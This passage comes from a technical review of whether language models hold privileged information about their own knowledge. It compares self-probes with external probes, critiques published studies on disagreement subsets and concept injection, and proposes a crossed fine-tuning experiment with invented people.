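| Kadavath and colleagues' A and B (TriviaQA) | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.013 |
| Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B (MMLU) | 0.747 | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.732 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B (MMLU) | 0.730 | 0.737 | 0.728 | 0.703 | 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B (MMLU) | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.714 | 0.005 |

All three MMLU pairs fail the reciprocal test, because in each pair B predicted both models better than A did. The estimates of s are all positive but tiny. Qwen2.5-7B's prediction of itself appears in the table twice, as 0.730 and 0.719, so two runs of the same comparison can differ by about as much as the effect. These results are good evidence against a large self-advantage, but they don't settle whether there is a small one.

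Xiao and colleagues also let the predictors see the target's answer. Qwen2.5-72B was then much better than Llama3-70B at telling whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.875 against 0.788. This is a poor test of self-monitoring because a stronger model can check the answer against its own knowledge, while a model that got the answer wrong will often repeat the mistake when it checks.

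Their main proposal is a single predictor that learns from many models' records. With the answers visible, a Qwen3-8B trained on eight models' records had an average AUROC 0.041 higher than versions trained on one model each. On Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight, its AUROC was 0.876, against 0.853 for a version trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. When the predictor saw only the question and the chosen option, removing the target's name from its training lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of what the predictor learns therefore applies to language models in general. However, the shared predictor was trained on eight times as many examples as each of the others, so its success doesn't show that individual models lack private information.

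Besides what it knows, a model might predict how it would behave. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about how they would behave if a prompt were different, and also on claims about each other's behavior. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own.

### Reports of confidence

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, yes or no, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, including SQuAD questions without their usual passages. They analyzed the answers with tetrachoric factor analysis, which assumes that a model says yes when its hidden level of confidence exceeds its own cut-off, and estimated how these hidden levels correlate across models. On SQuAD, a single shared factor explained about 55% of the variation, and models differed mainly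 in their cut-offs. The mathematics and coding data broke the method's assumptions, so they treat those results as exploratory.

A shared factor doesn't rule out self-knowledge, because models also tend to succeed on the same questions. The important question is whether the models' differences in confidence match their differences in success, which Moran and Whiting measure with *pairwise calibration*. For each question, they subtract model B's confidence from model A's, which gives 1, 0 or −1, and do the same with the models' results. Pairwise calibration is the rank correlation between these two differences across all questions (Kendall's tau-b, where 0 means no relationship). Difficulty largely cancels out because a hard question tends to lower both models' confidence and chance of success.

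The averages were 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Even these small values can arise without self-knowledge. If B fails every question and always predicts that it will, the differences between the two models depend only on A's confidence and results, so A can achieve good pairwise calibration just by recognising hard questions. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

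The exception arose because models with reasoning training, when asked whether they could solve a problem, often went ahead and solved it. The median correlation was 0.129 between a reasoning model and a non-reasoning one, and there was no significant correlation within either group. Trying a problem is a sensible way for a model to test whether it can solve one, but doing so isn't evidence that the model had represented its ability beforehand.

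The absence of self-knowledge in these reports is only weak evidence about the models' activations, which may contain information that the reports leave out. A single yes or no is also a crude measure, because two models that both answer yes may differ a lot in confidence. In a follow-up that sampled one model per benchmark 20 times, a simple classifier that counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in the model's reasoning about its confidence predicted correctness better than the sampled answers did on three of the six benchmarks.

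*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) says a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. Four models each wrote a sentence and judged whether their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks words, was high or low. The models did no better on themselves than on each other, and no better than chance. But temperature takes effect after the model has computed its activations for a word, so the only evidence of it is in the words chosen, which any other model can read too. A model could therefore fail this test even if it monitors its own knowledge very well.

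### Testing where the models disagree

The strongest positive evidence comes from *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026), which compared linear probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The probes used activations from every fifth layer at the last token of each question, before any answer. The factual questions came from Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and the math questions from MATH and GSM1K, a set of grade-school word problems. The study also trained external probes on a text-embedding model, a much stronger text baseline than the small encoders discussed earlier.

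On the full test sets, self-probes had no consistent advantage. Gemma's self-probes did somewhat better than the external probes on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were usually also the best external source for predicting the other models, which is consistent with Gemma encoding questions well.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a private signal. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. An external probe can therefore do well by detecting whether its own model will answer correctly, because the target's result is usually the same.

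Agreement between models can hide a self-probe's advantage only if its signal is weak, though. Suppose that two models each answer half of the questions correctly and agree on 80% of them. An external probe that perfectly predicted whether its own model was correct would have an AUROC of 0.8 for the target, while a perfect self-probe would have an AUROC of 1. If self-probes were nearly perfect, their advantage would be obvious on the full test sets.

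To expose a weaker signal, the team tested the probes on the *disagreement subset*, the questions that one of the two models answers correctly and the other does not. There is a good reason to do this. Under the item response formula given earlier, with a for a model's ability and b for a question's difficulty, and if the two models' results are otherwise independent,

P(A right, B wrong) / P(A wrong, B right) = e^(a_A − a_B)

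The difficulty b cancels out, so when the two models disagree on a question, its difficulty doesn't help predict which one got it right, even if one model is much better than the other. A probe that reads only difficulty should therefore have an AUROC of 0.5 on these questions.

The team trained the probes on all the questions and narrowed the set to those where the models disagreed only for testing. On those questions, the external model is right exactly when the target is wrong, so an external probe trained only on them could detect whether its own model is right and predict the opposite for the target.

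With this design, self-probes beat the external probes in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. Replacing the linear probes with small neural networks gave the same result. The advantage was close to zero in early layers, became reliably positive around layers 10 to 15, and grew with depth. On mathematics, self-probes had no advantage at any depth, and on GSM1K they usually did worse. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that a model's internal state contains privileged information about whether it will recall a fact, and that success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can detect.

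Another possible explanation for the mathematical result, as for the weak GSM8K scores earlier, is that at the last token of the question, the model has not yet written any reasoning to monitor.

### How the selection lowers external probes

Training on all the questions avoids one problem with the disagreement subset, but it teaches the external probe a rule that fails on that subset. The external model and the target usually succeed or fail together, so the probe learns to predict that the target will succeed whenever the external model seems likely to answer correctly. This rule is always wrong on the disagreements, where only one of the two models succeeds. To the extent that the probe relies on it, the probe's AUROC there falls below 0.5.

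A small effect of this kind is enough to produce the reported advantage. Suppose the self-probe detects only difficulty and has an AUROC of 0.50. If the external probe weakly predicts its own model's success, with a d′ of 0.1 on these questions, the selection turns that into a d′ of −0.1 for the target. The external probe's AUROC is then Φ(−0.1/√2), or about 0.47. The self-probe appears to have an advantage of 0.03, even though it contains no information about the target's knowledge.

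The absolute scores are therefore important. Ashuach and colleagues put the factual advantage at about 5%, which seems to be the share of the distance between the external probe's score and a perfect one that the self-probe covers:

share = (self − external) / (1 − external)

Dividing the difference in AUROC by this share gives 1 − external, and from that both scores. The paper prints both numbers in a table that adds a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as a target and as an external source. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the difference is 0.034 and the share is 6.8%, so the external probe scored 1 − 0.034/0.068 = 0.50 and the self-probe 0.53. The same calculation for the other factual results, averaged over layers, gives:

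| Target model (external AUROC → self AUROC) | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.55 → 0.57 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.48 → 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.52 → 0.54 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.50 → 0.52 | 0.56 → 0.57 | 0.56 → 0.57 |
| Qwen-3-32B | no difference | 0.46 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.55 |

(Rounding in the printed numbers makes these uncertain by up to about 0.03.)

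These scores are consistent with the paper's remark that AUROCs are substantially lower on the disagreements than on the full test sets. On the full TriviaQA test set, the same calculation gives Gemma's self-probe about 0.75. Several self-probes are barely distinguishable from guessing. Gemma's scored 0.50 on HotpotQA, where Gemma and Llama have 1,592 disagreements, enough that an uninformative probe's score would have a standard error of about 0.014. Llama's self-probe also scored about 0.50 on TriviaQA, but its advantage over the external probe counts as statistically significant because the external probe scored even lower.

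At the best layers, the three smaller models' self-probes scored about 0.53 to 0.59, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for the external probes. This is somewhat better evidence that the self-probes detect something real, but choosing the best of six or seven layers inflates the scores unless the choice uses separate data.

Checking only whether the self-probe beats 0.5, without the external probes, doesn't work either, because 0.5 isn't a reliable baseline. On the MATH disagreements, the same calculation gives about 0.66 for Gemma's self-probe and about 0.38 for Llama's, with the external probes within about 0.01 of them. Difficulty probably explains why Llama's self-probe does worse than guessing about its own model. The formula above assumes that both models' success falls off equally steeply as questions get harder. If Gemma's falls off more steeply, Gemma will be right on most of the easy disagreements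 and Llama on most of the hard ones. A probe that reads difficulty will then score above 0.5 for Gemma and below 0.5 for Llama. The same effect could raise or lower the factual scores.

A better comparison would use a third model, testing Gemma's self-probe against an external probe that reads Qwen's activations on the questions where Gemma and Llama disagree. Qwen is sometimes right when Gemma is right and sometimes when Llama is, so selecting these questions doesn't automatically make Qwen's correctness the opposite of Gemma's. Difficulty still affects both probes in the same way. The third model shouldn't be closely related to either of the others, since a close relative of Llama would tend to get the same questions right as Llama and bring back part of the problem. Ashuach and colleagues' three models are enough to run this test without new data.

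Ashuach and colleagues consider one alternative explanation, that disagreements are mostly borderline questions and this shift in the data might favour self-probes. They reply that a general shift should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the external probes got much worse and the self-probes kept an advantage. This reasonably answers the objection about borderline questions, but the selection effect would also make the external probes' performance fall more.

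The growth with depth is ambiguous for the same reason. Ashuach and colleagues attribute it to the target retrieving facts from memory in its middle and later layers. But the external model presumably retrieves facts in its later layers too. The external probe would then have more information about the external model's success and would score even lower on the disagreements.

The full test sets don't have this problem, and the formulas for s apply to them. In the table with Qwen-3-32B, Gemma's self-probe beat its best external rival by 0.017 to 0.021 on the three factual datasets, while Llama's ranged from 0.012 worse to 0.002 better. Averaging the two differences for each dataset gives an s of 0.005 to 0.010 for this pair, or higher if the best rival was one of the other models. That is close to the estimates from Kadavath and colleagues and from Xiao and colleagues. Repeated estimates near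 0.01 are consistent with a small self-advantage on factual questions, but they don't prove it.

### Encoding that differs by topic

Input difficulty could still explain a clear pass on the reciprocal test. The test rules out one model encoding all questions better than the other, but each model may encode different questions better. Suppose A trained on a lot of medical text and B on a lot of football reports. A's activations distinguish common diseases from rare ones, and A answers questions about the common ones correctly. B learned almost no medicine, so it gets both kinds wrong and its activations barely distinguish them. The roles are reversed for football. A's activations will then predict A's medical successes better than B's can, and B's will predict B's football successes better than A's can. Both models pass, although each probe detects only how obscure a disease or player is.

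Ashuach and colleagues' *lexical-only control* suggests that this kind of familiarity explains much of the probes' performance. They reduced each question to its names and nouns, put these into a sentence of the form "This text discusses ...", and ran it through the target model. They then trained probes on the resulting activations to predict whether the model had answered the original question correctly. These probes kept 54% of the original probes' above-chance performance on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA. The shortened text often doesn't show which fact the question asks for, so in those cases the model can't be checking whether it has that fact. The figure for MATH was 76%, probably because words such as "eigenvalue" identify advanced topics. On GSM1K, the probes fell to chance.

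The control would be more useful if run on the disagreements, with a third model's activations for comparison. If the self-advantage remained there when the model saw only the names and nouns, it would reflect familiarity with the subject. If it appeared only when the model saw the full question, the activations would more plausibly contain information about the particular fact.

Restricting the reciprocal test to one narrow topic at a time would also help, since A's better knowledge of medicine then can't give it an advantage on questions about football. But even within medicine, two separately trained models can encode the same diseases with different precision. Versions of a single model that differ only in a few facts would encode them much more similarly.

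## Changing what a model knows while the question stays the same

The most direct way to separate knowledge from difficulty is to change what a model knows and ask it the same question again. Hampton did this with his monkeys by sometimes giving them nothing to remember. *Does This Look Familiar to You?* (2025), which trains a classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar text, notes that controlling the model's original training would be ideal. Few researchers can afford that, but many can teach a finished model some new facts.

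Comparing copies of one model also avoids most of the encoding differences that complicate comparisons between unrelated models, such as those by Ashuach and colleagues. No one seems to have published the strongest version of the experiment, so the design below is a proposal assembled from existing parts.

### The crossed design

The experiment needs two copies of one model, each of which knows what the other doesn't:

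1. Invent 1,000 people and give each a birthplace, drawn at random from a list of 50 cities so that the name gives no hint of the answer.
2. Ask the base model about all of them several times, and replace anyone whose birthplace it reliably gets right.
3. Split the people at random into two halves. Train copy A on texts that give the birthplaces of the first half and copy B on texts about the second half, with the same amount of text and the same settings.
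4. Ask both copies about all 1,000 people and save the activation at the end of each question. This gives 2,000 cases.
5. Keep only the questions that exactly one copy answers correctly.
6. Train the probe on both copies' cases for some of the people, and test it on both copies' cases for the rest.

Each remaining question now appears once as known and once as unknown. A predictor that sees only the text must therefore score exactly 0.5 when the results are pooled. Four questions are enough to show why. Suppose that a text predictor gives them these scores:

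| Question about | Text score | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.9 | knows | doesn't know |
| Person 2 | 0.7 | knows | doesn't know |
| Person 3 | 0.4 | doesn't know | knows |
| Person 4 | 0.2 | doesn't know | knows |

The four known cases have the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and so do the four unknown cases. That makes 16 pairs of a known case and an unknown one. The known case has the higher score in six pairs, the lower score in six, and the same score in four. Ties count as half, so

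AUROC = (6 + 4 × ½) / 16 = 0.5

The same holds for any number of questions and any scores. Page views, human difficulty ratings, a commercial text encoder and the activations of an outside model would all score 0.5, so the researcher doesn't have to guess which features of a question matter or measure them accurately. If a probe scores reliably above 0.5 on new people, it must be using a difference between the copies.

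Step 5 is necessary because some facts are harder to learn than others. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 birthplaces stay unknown to both copies, perhaps because the names are awkward. Without step 5, there would be 900 known cases and 1,100 unknown ones, and a text predictor that recognised the awkward names would have an AUROC of 0.59.

The second copy is necessary because training changes more than the facts a model knows. If a researcher compared one trained copy with the untouched base model, every known case would come from the trained copy, and a probe could score 1 by recognising that copy. In the crossed design, each copy supplies about half of the known cases, so a probe that only recognises the copy scores about 0.5. A probe could still combine the copy's identity with its memory of particular people, so the test has to use people the probe hasn't seen.

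### Controlling for familiarity

This basic version is seriously flawed because a probe can succeed by detecting whether the name is familiar. Copy A's training data includes the first 500 people but none of the others. Ferrando and colleagues found directions in Gemma 2 that roughly track whether a name is familiar.

The solution is to give each person a second attribute, such as an employer, and to cross the attributes too:

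| | Copy A learns | Copy B learns |
|---|---|---|
| People 1 to 500 | birthplace | employer |
| People 501 to 1,000 | employer | birthplace |

Every name now appears equally often in both copies' training data, and each copy can recall one fact about each person. If Maren Tolvik is one of the first 500, copy A can recall where she was born, while copy B can recall only where she works. A probe that detects familiar names should give both copies about the same score.

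The design also includes a check. As with the *Inception* prompts, the activation at the end of Tolvik's name is the same for both questions if her name comes first. If each copy has learned all the intended facts and no others, it can answer one question but not the other, so a probe that reads the activation at the name must score exactly 0.5 over both questions. A higher score at the end of the question would show that the activation there depends on the particular fact.

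A probe might also detect a familiar combination of person and topic, because copy A was trained on sentences about Tolvik's birth and copy B on sentences about her job. To control for this, experimenters could also train copy B on sentences such as "Maren Tolvik still visits the city where she was born", which mention her birthplace without naming it, and copy A on similar sentences about her job. If the probe still worked, that would be good evidence that the activation depends on having the answer. But the probe could be detecting the knowledge state itself, not a separate representation of it.

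### The closest published experiments

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could tell which invented facts it knew. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on half of the question-and-answer pairs in FictionalQA, a dataset about fictional events, which raised its accuracy from 1.45% to 51.64%. When they then asked it separately whether it knew each answer, its yes-or-no replies had a d′ of only 0.20 (an AUROC of about 0.56).

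Next, they trained the model to assess itself on real trivia. They made many slightly altered versions of the model, rewarded those that answered correctly and judged their own knowledge correctly, and moved the model's parameters towards those of the better versions. On the fictional questions, d′ rose to 0.65 (an AUROC of about 0.68), although accuracy barely changed. The model had never practised judging its knowledge of those events, so something it learned from trivia carried over.

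Park and colleagues argue that this rules out familiarity as an explanation, because nobody had written about the events before the dataset appeared. But their training made half of the questions familiar. A model that recognises a question from training can answer yes without checking whether it has the answer. Adding a second copy wouldn't by itself rule out this explanation, but the familiarity control would.

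Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, trained seven models to answer factual questions. They asked each model about the same facts before and after training, and measured how well its stated judgement of whether it could answer matched whether it answered correctly. Accuracy rose in all seven models, by 2 to 12 percentage points, but the AUROC of the judgement fell in six. The largest fall was in Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.739 to 0.519.

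We would expect this if the models were judging difficulty, or what they used to know. But the training may instead have damaged their ability to judge. In another run, with Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC fell from 0.702 to 0.458 on the questions used in training, but it also fell from 0.688 to 0.519 on trivia questions left out of the training. A failure to notice newly learned facts can't easily explain the second fall. Training the seven models on judgement after the update raised each model's AUROC above its original level.

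Fu and colleagues also trained judgement on a series of versions saved during the update. The same question could be labelled "can answer" in one version and "can't answer" in another, so memorising one label per question wouldn't work. The crossed design uses the same principle, but Fu and colleagues' versions lie on a single path, where later versions have both more knowledge and more training, and some questions keep the same label throughout.

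### Making facts that only one copy knows

The invented names have to look real without referring to anything that exists. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) generated names of places and other things from the statistics of real ones, then removed any that turned up in databases, web searches or word lists. The paper acknowledges that this can't guarantee that a name is absent from private training data.

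If a model's training corpus is public, one can count how often an entity appears in it. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) reports these counts for the Pythia models, which were trained only on the Pile, a public collection. Depending on the relation, the median real entity appeared 112 to 1,989 times and the median invented one 0 to 2 times. Another useful check is to question the base model about the new facts before training it on them. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026), six base models correctly answered 3.8% to 6.0% of the questions about supposedly new facts before this training. For some of the experiments, the researchers discarded every fact that the base model already got right.

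In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) describe a good way to write the training texts. They gave each invented person six attributes, wrote a sentence for each attribute from a pool of templates, and put the sentences in random order. For each person, they used some templates only for testing, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

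They measured knowledge by the model's log loss on the words that state the attribute. A model that knows how common each value is, but nothing about individuals, can do no better than the entropy of the values:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

If a model knows only that the 50 cities are equally likely, its loss is log 50, or about 3.9. A loss clearly below that shows the model has learned something about particular people. Loss is a more sensitive measure than the number of right answers because it also reflects partial knowledge.

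Two of their results suggest problems for the crossed design. As soon as their models learned facts about some people, they became overconfident about people they had never seen, so a copy's confident answer doesn't show that it knows the fact. Fine-tuning on new people also quickly corrupted what the models already knew. These were small models trained from scratch, and larger ones may be less affected, but testing both copies on real facts after training still makes sense.

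Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, show how to check that training has taught a specific fact and not just a word. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The training texts were paraphrased statements, with no questions. They tested the models with target queries about these facts and with control queries, such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria and which disease penicillin cures. A model that had only learned to mention Hoibalbali whenever a disease comes up would pass some target queries but fail the controls.

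They also found that models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. Partway through training, a copy might confirm that Maren Tolvik was born in Lisbon but name another city when asked where she was born. Whether the copy counts as knowing the fact therefore depends on which test is used. The simplest solution is to train until the two tests agree for most facts and drop the facts on which they still disagree.

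### Traces of the training texts

A probe may detect how a model learned something instead of whether it knows it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Believe It or Not*, when they tested whether models believe false facts that researchers implant in them. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents supporting 20 false facts and 20 true ones, then trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. When tested on facts left out of the probes' training, the probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false and only the most plausible ones as true.

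The model may not have fully believed the falsehoods, but Slocum and colleagues warn that the probes could instead be detecting accidental features of the training, such as an unusual mix of words. They implanted the true facts partly to prevent this, since a probe that labeled everything synthetic as false would get those wrong. Even so, when they broke one probe down into simpler features, some of those features responded to how normal a statement seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the team suspects that the probe relied on this difference.

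Crossing the copies doesn't remove such traces, because the copy that knows Tolvik's birthplace is also the one that read synthetic documents about it. The version with two attributes helps, since both copies then read documents about her in the same style. A stronger remedy is to train the probe only on real trivia, which the model learned from ordinary text, and test it on the invented people. The probe then can't learn to detect the traces that synthetic documents leave. This test is also more useful, because the dispute is about what probes trained on real questions measure.

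### Checkpoints and unlearning

Researchers who can't train their own copies of a model can use *checkpoints*, versions that its developers saved during training. Tamoyan and colleagues trained probes on checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B taken every 5,000 steps from step 0 to step 143,000. At step 0, the probes did no better than the baseline. Their accuracy rose early in training and then levelled off, and the team concluded that factual self-awareness emerges rapidly.

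This is weak evidence of self-awareness. The final model's probes had an average test accuracy of 0.831, compared with a baseline of 0.803, which appears to be the score for always predicting the more common label. Their AUROC of 0.842 shows that they found a signal, but accuracy is a poor measure of how that signal changes during training. When about 80% of facts are forgotten, a probe may detect that film questions are more often known than questions about footballers and still get its highest accuracy by always predicting "forgotten". So the result at step 0 doesn't show that the untrained network's activations were uninformative. The early rise in accuracy could also come from the model learning which names are common.

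A better analysis would follow individual questions. Suppose that the model learns the answer to question q between steps 20,000 and 40,000 but doesn't learn the answer to question r until later. With s₂₀ and s₄₀ as the probe's scores at those two steps, the quantity of interest is

[s₄₀(q) − s₂₀(q)] − [s₄₀(r) − s₂₀(r)]

Any drift that affects both questions equally cancels out, but familiarity doesn't, because a model that has just learned a fact about someone has usually also read more about that person.

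*Unlearning* instead trains a model to lose facts it already has. In the crossed design, copy A could unlearn half of a set of real facts and copy B the other half. The facts would then come from ordinary text, and both copies would already be familiar with every name. However, it is hard to make sure that the knowledge is gone. When Davidson and colleagues continued training models on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the invented answers much faster than the ability to verify them. When they replaced an answer with a new one, models often gave the new answer but accepted both as correct.

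*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) offers a way to check whether a fact has been removed, by reading from a model's activations which of several candidate answers it recognises as correct. After unlearning, this signal fell to the level seen for facts the model had never known, which distinguished unlearned models from ones that were only hiding an answer. A copy that still recognises the right answer shouldn't count as ignorant of it. Even successful removal may leave a trace, such as a tendency to refuse, so a probe trained on untouched facts is again the safer choice.

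### Frozen and refitted probes

A *frozen* probe keeps the weights it learned on the original model, while a *refitted* probe is trained again on the changed model's activations. If a frozen probe performs worse on the changed model, the result is hard to interpret, because the information may have disappeared or the model may now represent it along a different direction.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used prompts that assigned a task to each of several names, and a probe that had to read from the activation which task belonged to the name in the question. As a model went through reinforcement learning on coding problems, accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for a frozen probe and to 0.792 for a refitted one.

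The frozen probe therefore lost 0.150 and the refitted one 0.072. About half of the frozen probe's decline came from being out of date. The other half could come from lost information or from information that became harder for a simple probe to read, and Ravulapalli and Chadha say their comparison can't separate the two. The effect may differ in size for stored facts, because the information here was in the prompt.

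Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the base model, teaches the model the birthplaces of 500 invented people, and finds that the probe's scores for those questions haven't changed. The probe may be measuring only difficulty, or it may no longer fit the model after the training. Refitting it on the new facts would solve the second problem, but would also let the probe pick up traces of the synthetic text. A good compromise is to refit the probe on real trivia in each copy of the model, confirm that it still works on other real trivia, and only then apply it to the invented people.

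### Changing the activations directly

Researchers can also leave the parameters alone and alter the activations while the model reads a fixed text. Fu and colleagues did this to find where a model's judgement of its own knowledge arises. They corrupted the name in a question, restored the original activations one layer at a time, and measured how far the yes-or-no judgement recovered. In Qwen2.5-7B, recovery was greatest about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Earlier work on other models had placed factual recall about one-third of the way through. Fu and colleagues suggest that the judgement is separate from recall. But restoring the activations for a name also restores its familiarity, so the experiment doesn't show that the judgement draws on the model's knowledge of the answer.

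In 2025, Lindsey tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could notice a change to their activations. Singh and colleagues describe the procedure, called *concept injection*. The model first reads an explanation that the experimenter will plant artificial thoughts in its processing on some of the trials. On those trials, the researcher adds a vector representing a concept, such as dogs, to the activations at the words that open the trial. The model then has to say whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The Claude models sometimes succeeded and rarely reported a thought when none had been injected.

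The text is the same with and without the injection, so a text-only predictor scores 0.5, just as in the crossed design. This rules out the explanation that applied to the neurofeedback experiments, where the label could be predicted from the sentence itself. But a model could pass by detecting that something is odd, as it might detect a garbled sentence, without distinguishing its own internal state from its input.

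Singh and colleagues tested this by adding a third condition, in which they changed the prompt and left the activations alone. They might tell the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. At first, the model could report only an injected thought or no interference. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt had changed. Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported anything.

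The researchers then asked the models to choose between a manipulated prompt, an injected thought and no interference. None of the three models could reliably tell injected thoughts from manipulated prompts. Llama scored close to chance and favoured "injected thought", while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that models may succeed on the original task by detecting anomalies in general.

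That conclusion seems right, but the experiment is weaker evidence that the models can't detect their internal states. The manipulation was visible in the prompt, so a model could have identified it just by reading. A model that fails to do even that may be confused by the task or strongly biased toward one answer. A prompt about an obsession also changes the activations and may leave the model in much the same state as an injection would. In that case, a model could detect the state correctly and be wrong only about its cause.

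Other work from 2026 supports the anomaly explanation. Lederman and Mahowald found that models can detect an injection even when they can't identify the concept, and that they often guess common words such as "apple". Macar and colleagues traced detection in Gemma 3 27B to a circuit that responds to anomalies. Adding a learned vector increased detection by about 75% for new concepts and left most of the underlying computation unchanged. A model's reports therefore depend heavily on how readily it signals a problem.

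This matters because models tend to say yes when asked whether they noticed something, and *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) cites this bias as a reason to avoid such questions. Several researchers now ask the model where the injection happened instead. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) argues that this removes some of the problems with yes-or-no detection. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), for example, each prompt contains ten labelled tokens. The researchers inject a concept at one of them, or at none, and the model has to give the right label or answer "none".

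A bias toward answering yes doesn't help on this task, but the model can still use anomaly detection and pick whichever of the ten positions looks strangest. A stricter version would put an out-of-place word at one position and an injection at another, and ask the model which position has the injection.

A model can also fail to report an injected state. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a state representing pain. The state changed the model's behaviour, a probe could still decode it where the answer forms, and the model could be trained to name it without error. Without that training, the model reported the state no more often than under matched controls, with one exception, where the difference was 2.2 percentage points.

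## Interpreting what is still decodable after the controls

Suppose that a probe still predicts a model's correctness after good controls for the question. The predictive power that remains is its *residual decodability*. A monitoring representation could produce it, but so could several more ordinary things, which it makes sense to test first:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
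|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured difficulty | The residual shrinks as the measures of difficulty improve | An AUROC above 0.5 in the crossed design |
| Better encoding of the question | A stronger text encoder, or another good model's activations, would do as well | An AUROC above 0.5 in the crossed design |
| Traces of training | The score rises once the model has read about the subject, even if the text left out the answer | The score rises only when the text gives the answer |
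| Strength of recall | Removing the signal also makes the model's answers worse | Removing the signal leaves the answers as accurate as before |
| The answer itself, already computed | The signal appears no earlier than the answer and depends on which answer it is | The probe separates right from wrong cases in which the model gives the same answer |
| A monitoring representation | The signal can change without any change in recall, and it works on new topics | Whatever changes the signal changes recall just as much |

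The crossed design controls for both difficulty and encoding because a predictor given only the text scores exactly 0.5 there. A researcher who can't train two copies of a model has to check whether the residual shrinks as the controls improve. In the earlier example of a probe that measures only difficulty, controlling for a difficulty score based on eight models, with a reliability of 0.68, would leave a partial correlation of about 0.15. By the Spearman–Brown formula, using 30 similar models would raise the reliability to about 0.89, which would reduce the partial correlation to 0.06. If the partial correlation stayed at 0.15, difficulty would be a poor explanation for it, unless the pool as a whole gives a biased measure of difficulty.

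Strength of recall is harder to rule out as an explanation. A model that has learned where Maren Tolvik was born presumably retrieves the city while it processes the question, and a probe could measure how strong this retrieval is. The probe could do this even if the model had no separate representation of what it knows.

Cheang and colleagues' associated hallucinations can't show whether the remaining signal reflects recall strength or self-monitoring, because a probe of recall strength and an inaccurate monitor would both misclassify them. Removing the signal and testing whether the model can still answer is more informative.

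A probe could also be detecting the answer itself. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) trained probes to predict whether medical vision-language models would commit to an answer or abstain when the image was degraded. Probes at the question scored 0.747 to 0.983, while those at the start of the answer scored 0.991 to 1.000. The paper rightly interprets the near-perfect scores as a sign of where the model produces its response, not as evidence of prediction. In written reasoning, a probe for the final answer may only detect whichever answer the model is about to mention. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) therefore recommends training a second probe for the upcoming mention at the same position and showing that the final-answer signal remains after controlling for it.

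In the crossed design, one can hold the answer fixed by using only cases where a copy answers "Lisbon" and comparing the people for whom this is right with those for whom it's a wrong guess. If the probe still separates the two groups, it isn't just detecting the answer "Lisbon", though it may still be detecting how strongly the model recalled it.

### Why information missing from the text is not enough

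Singh and colleagues argue that even a signal that nobody could find in the text may not show monitoring. Their argument has four steps:

1. Introspection in the strong sense requires a second-order representation, which is a state that represents something about another of the model's states. An example would be a representation that its answer was only a guess.
2. If a model could produce a report from the input alone, the report is no evidence of such a representation. It must therefore depend on information that isn't available in the input.
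3. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Every computation in a language model runs on hidden states, so a report can depend on them without any special machinery for inspecting them.
4. One state doesn't represent another just because the two vary together. A report that accurately follows a hidden state may therefore come from ordinary processing.

They compare this with sentiment analysis. A model that classifies a film review as positive computes the result from its hidden states, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting on its representation of the review. Now suppose researchers use those same hidden states to define a label that they can't work out from the review. The label seems to them to be private to the model, but the model could produce it the same way it produces the sentiment.

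*How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty* (2025) similarly distinguishes first-order representations in the brain, which are about the environment, from higher-order ones, which are about the first-order representations, including how reliable they are. By this standard, a stored birthplace and the process of retrieving it are both first-order.

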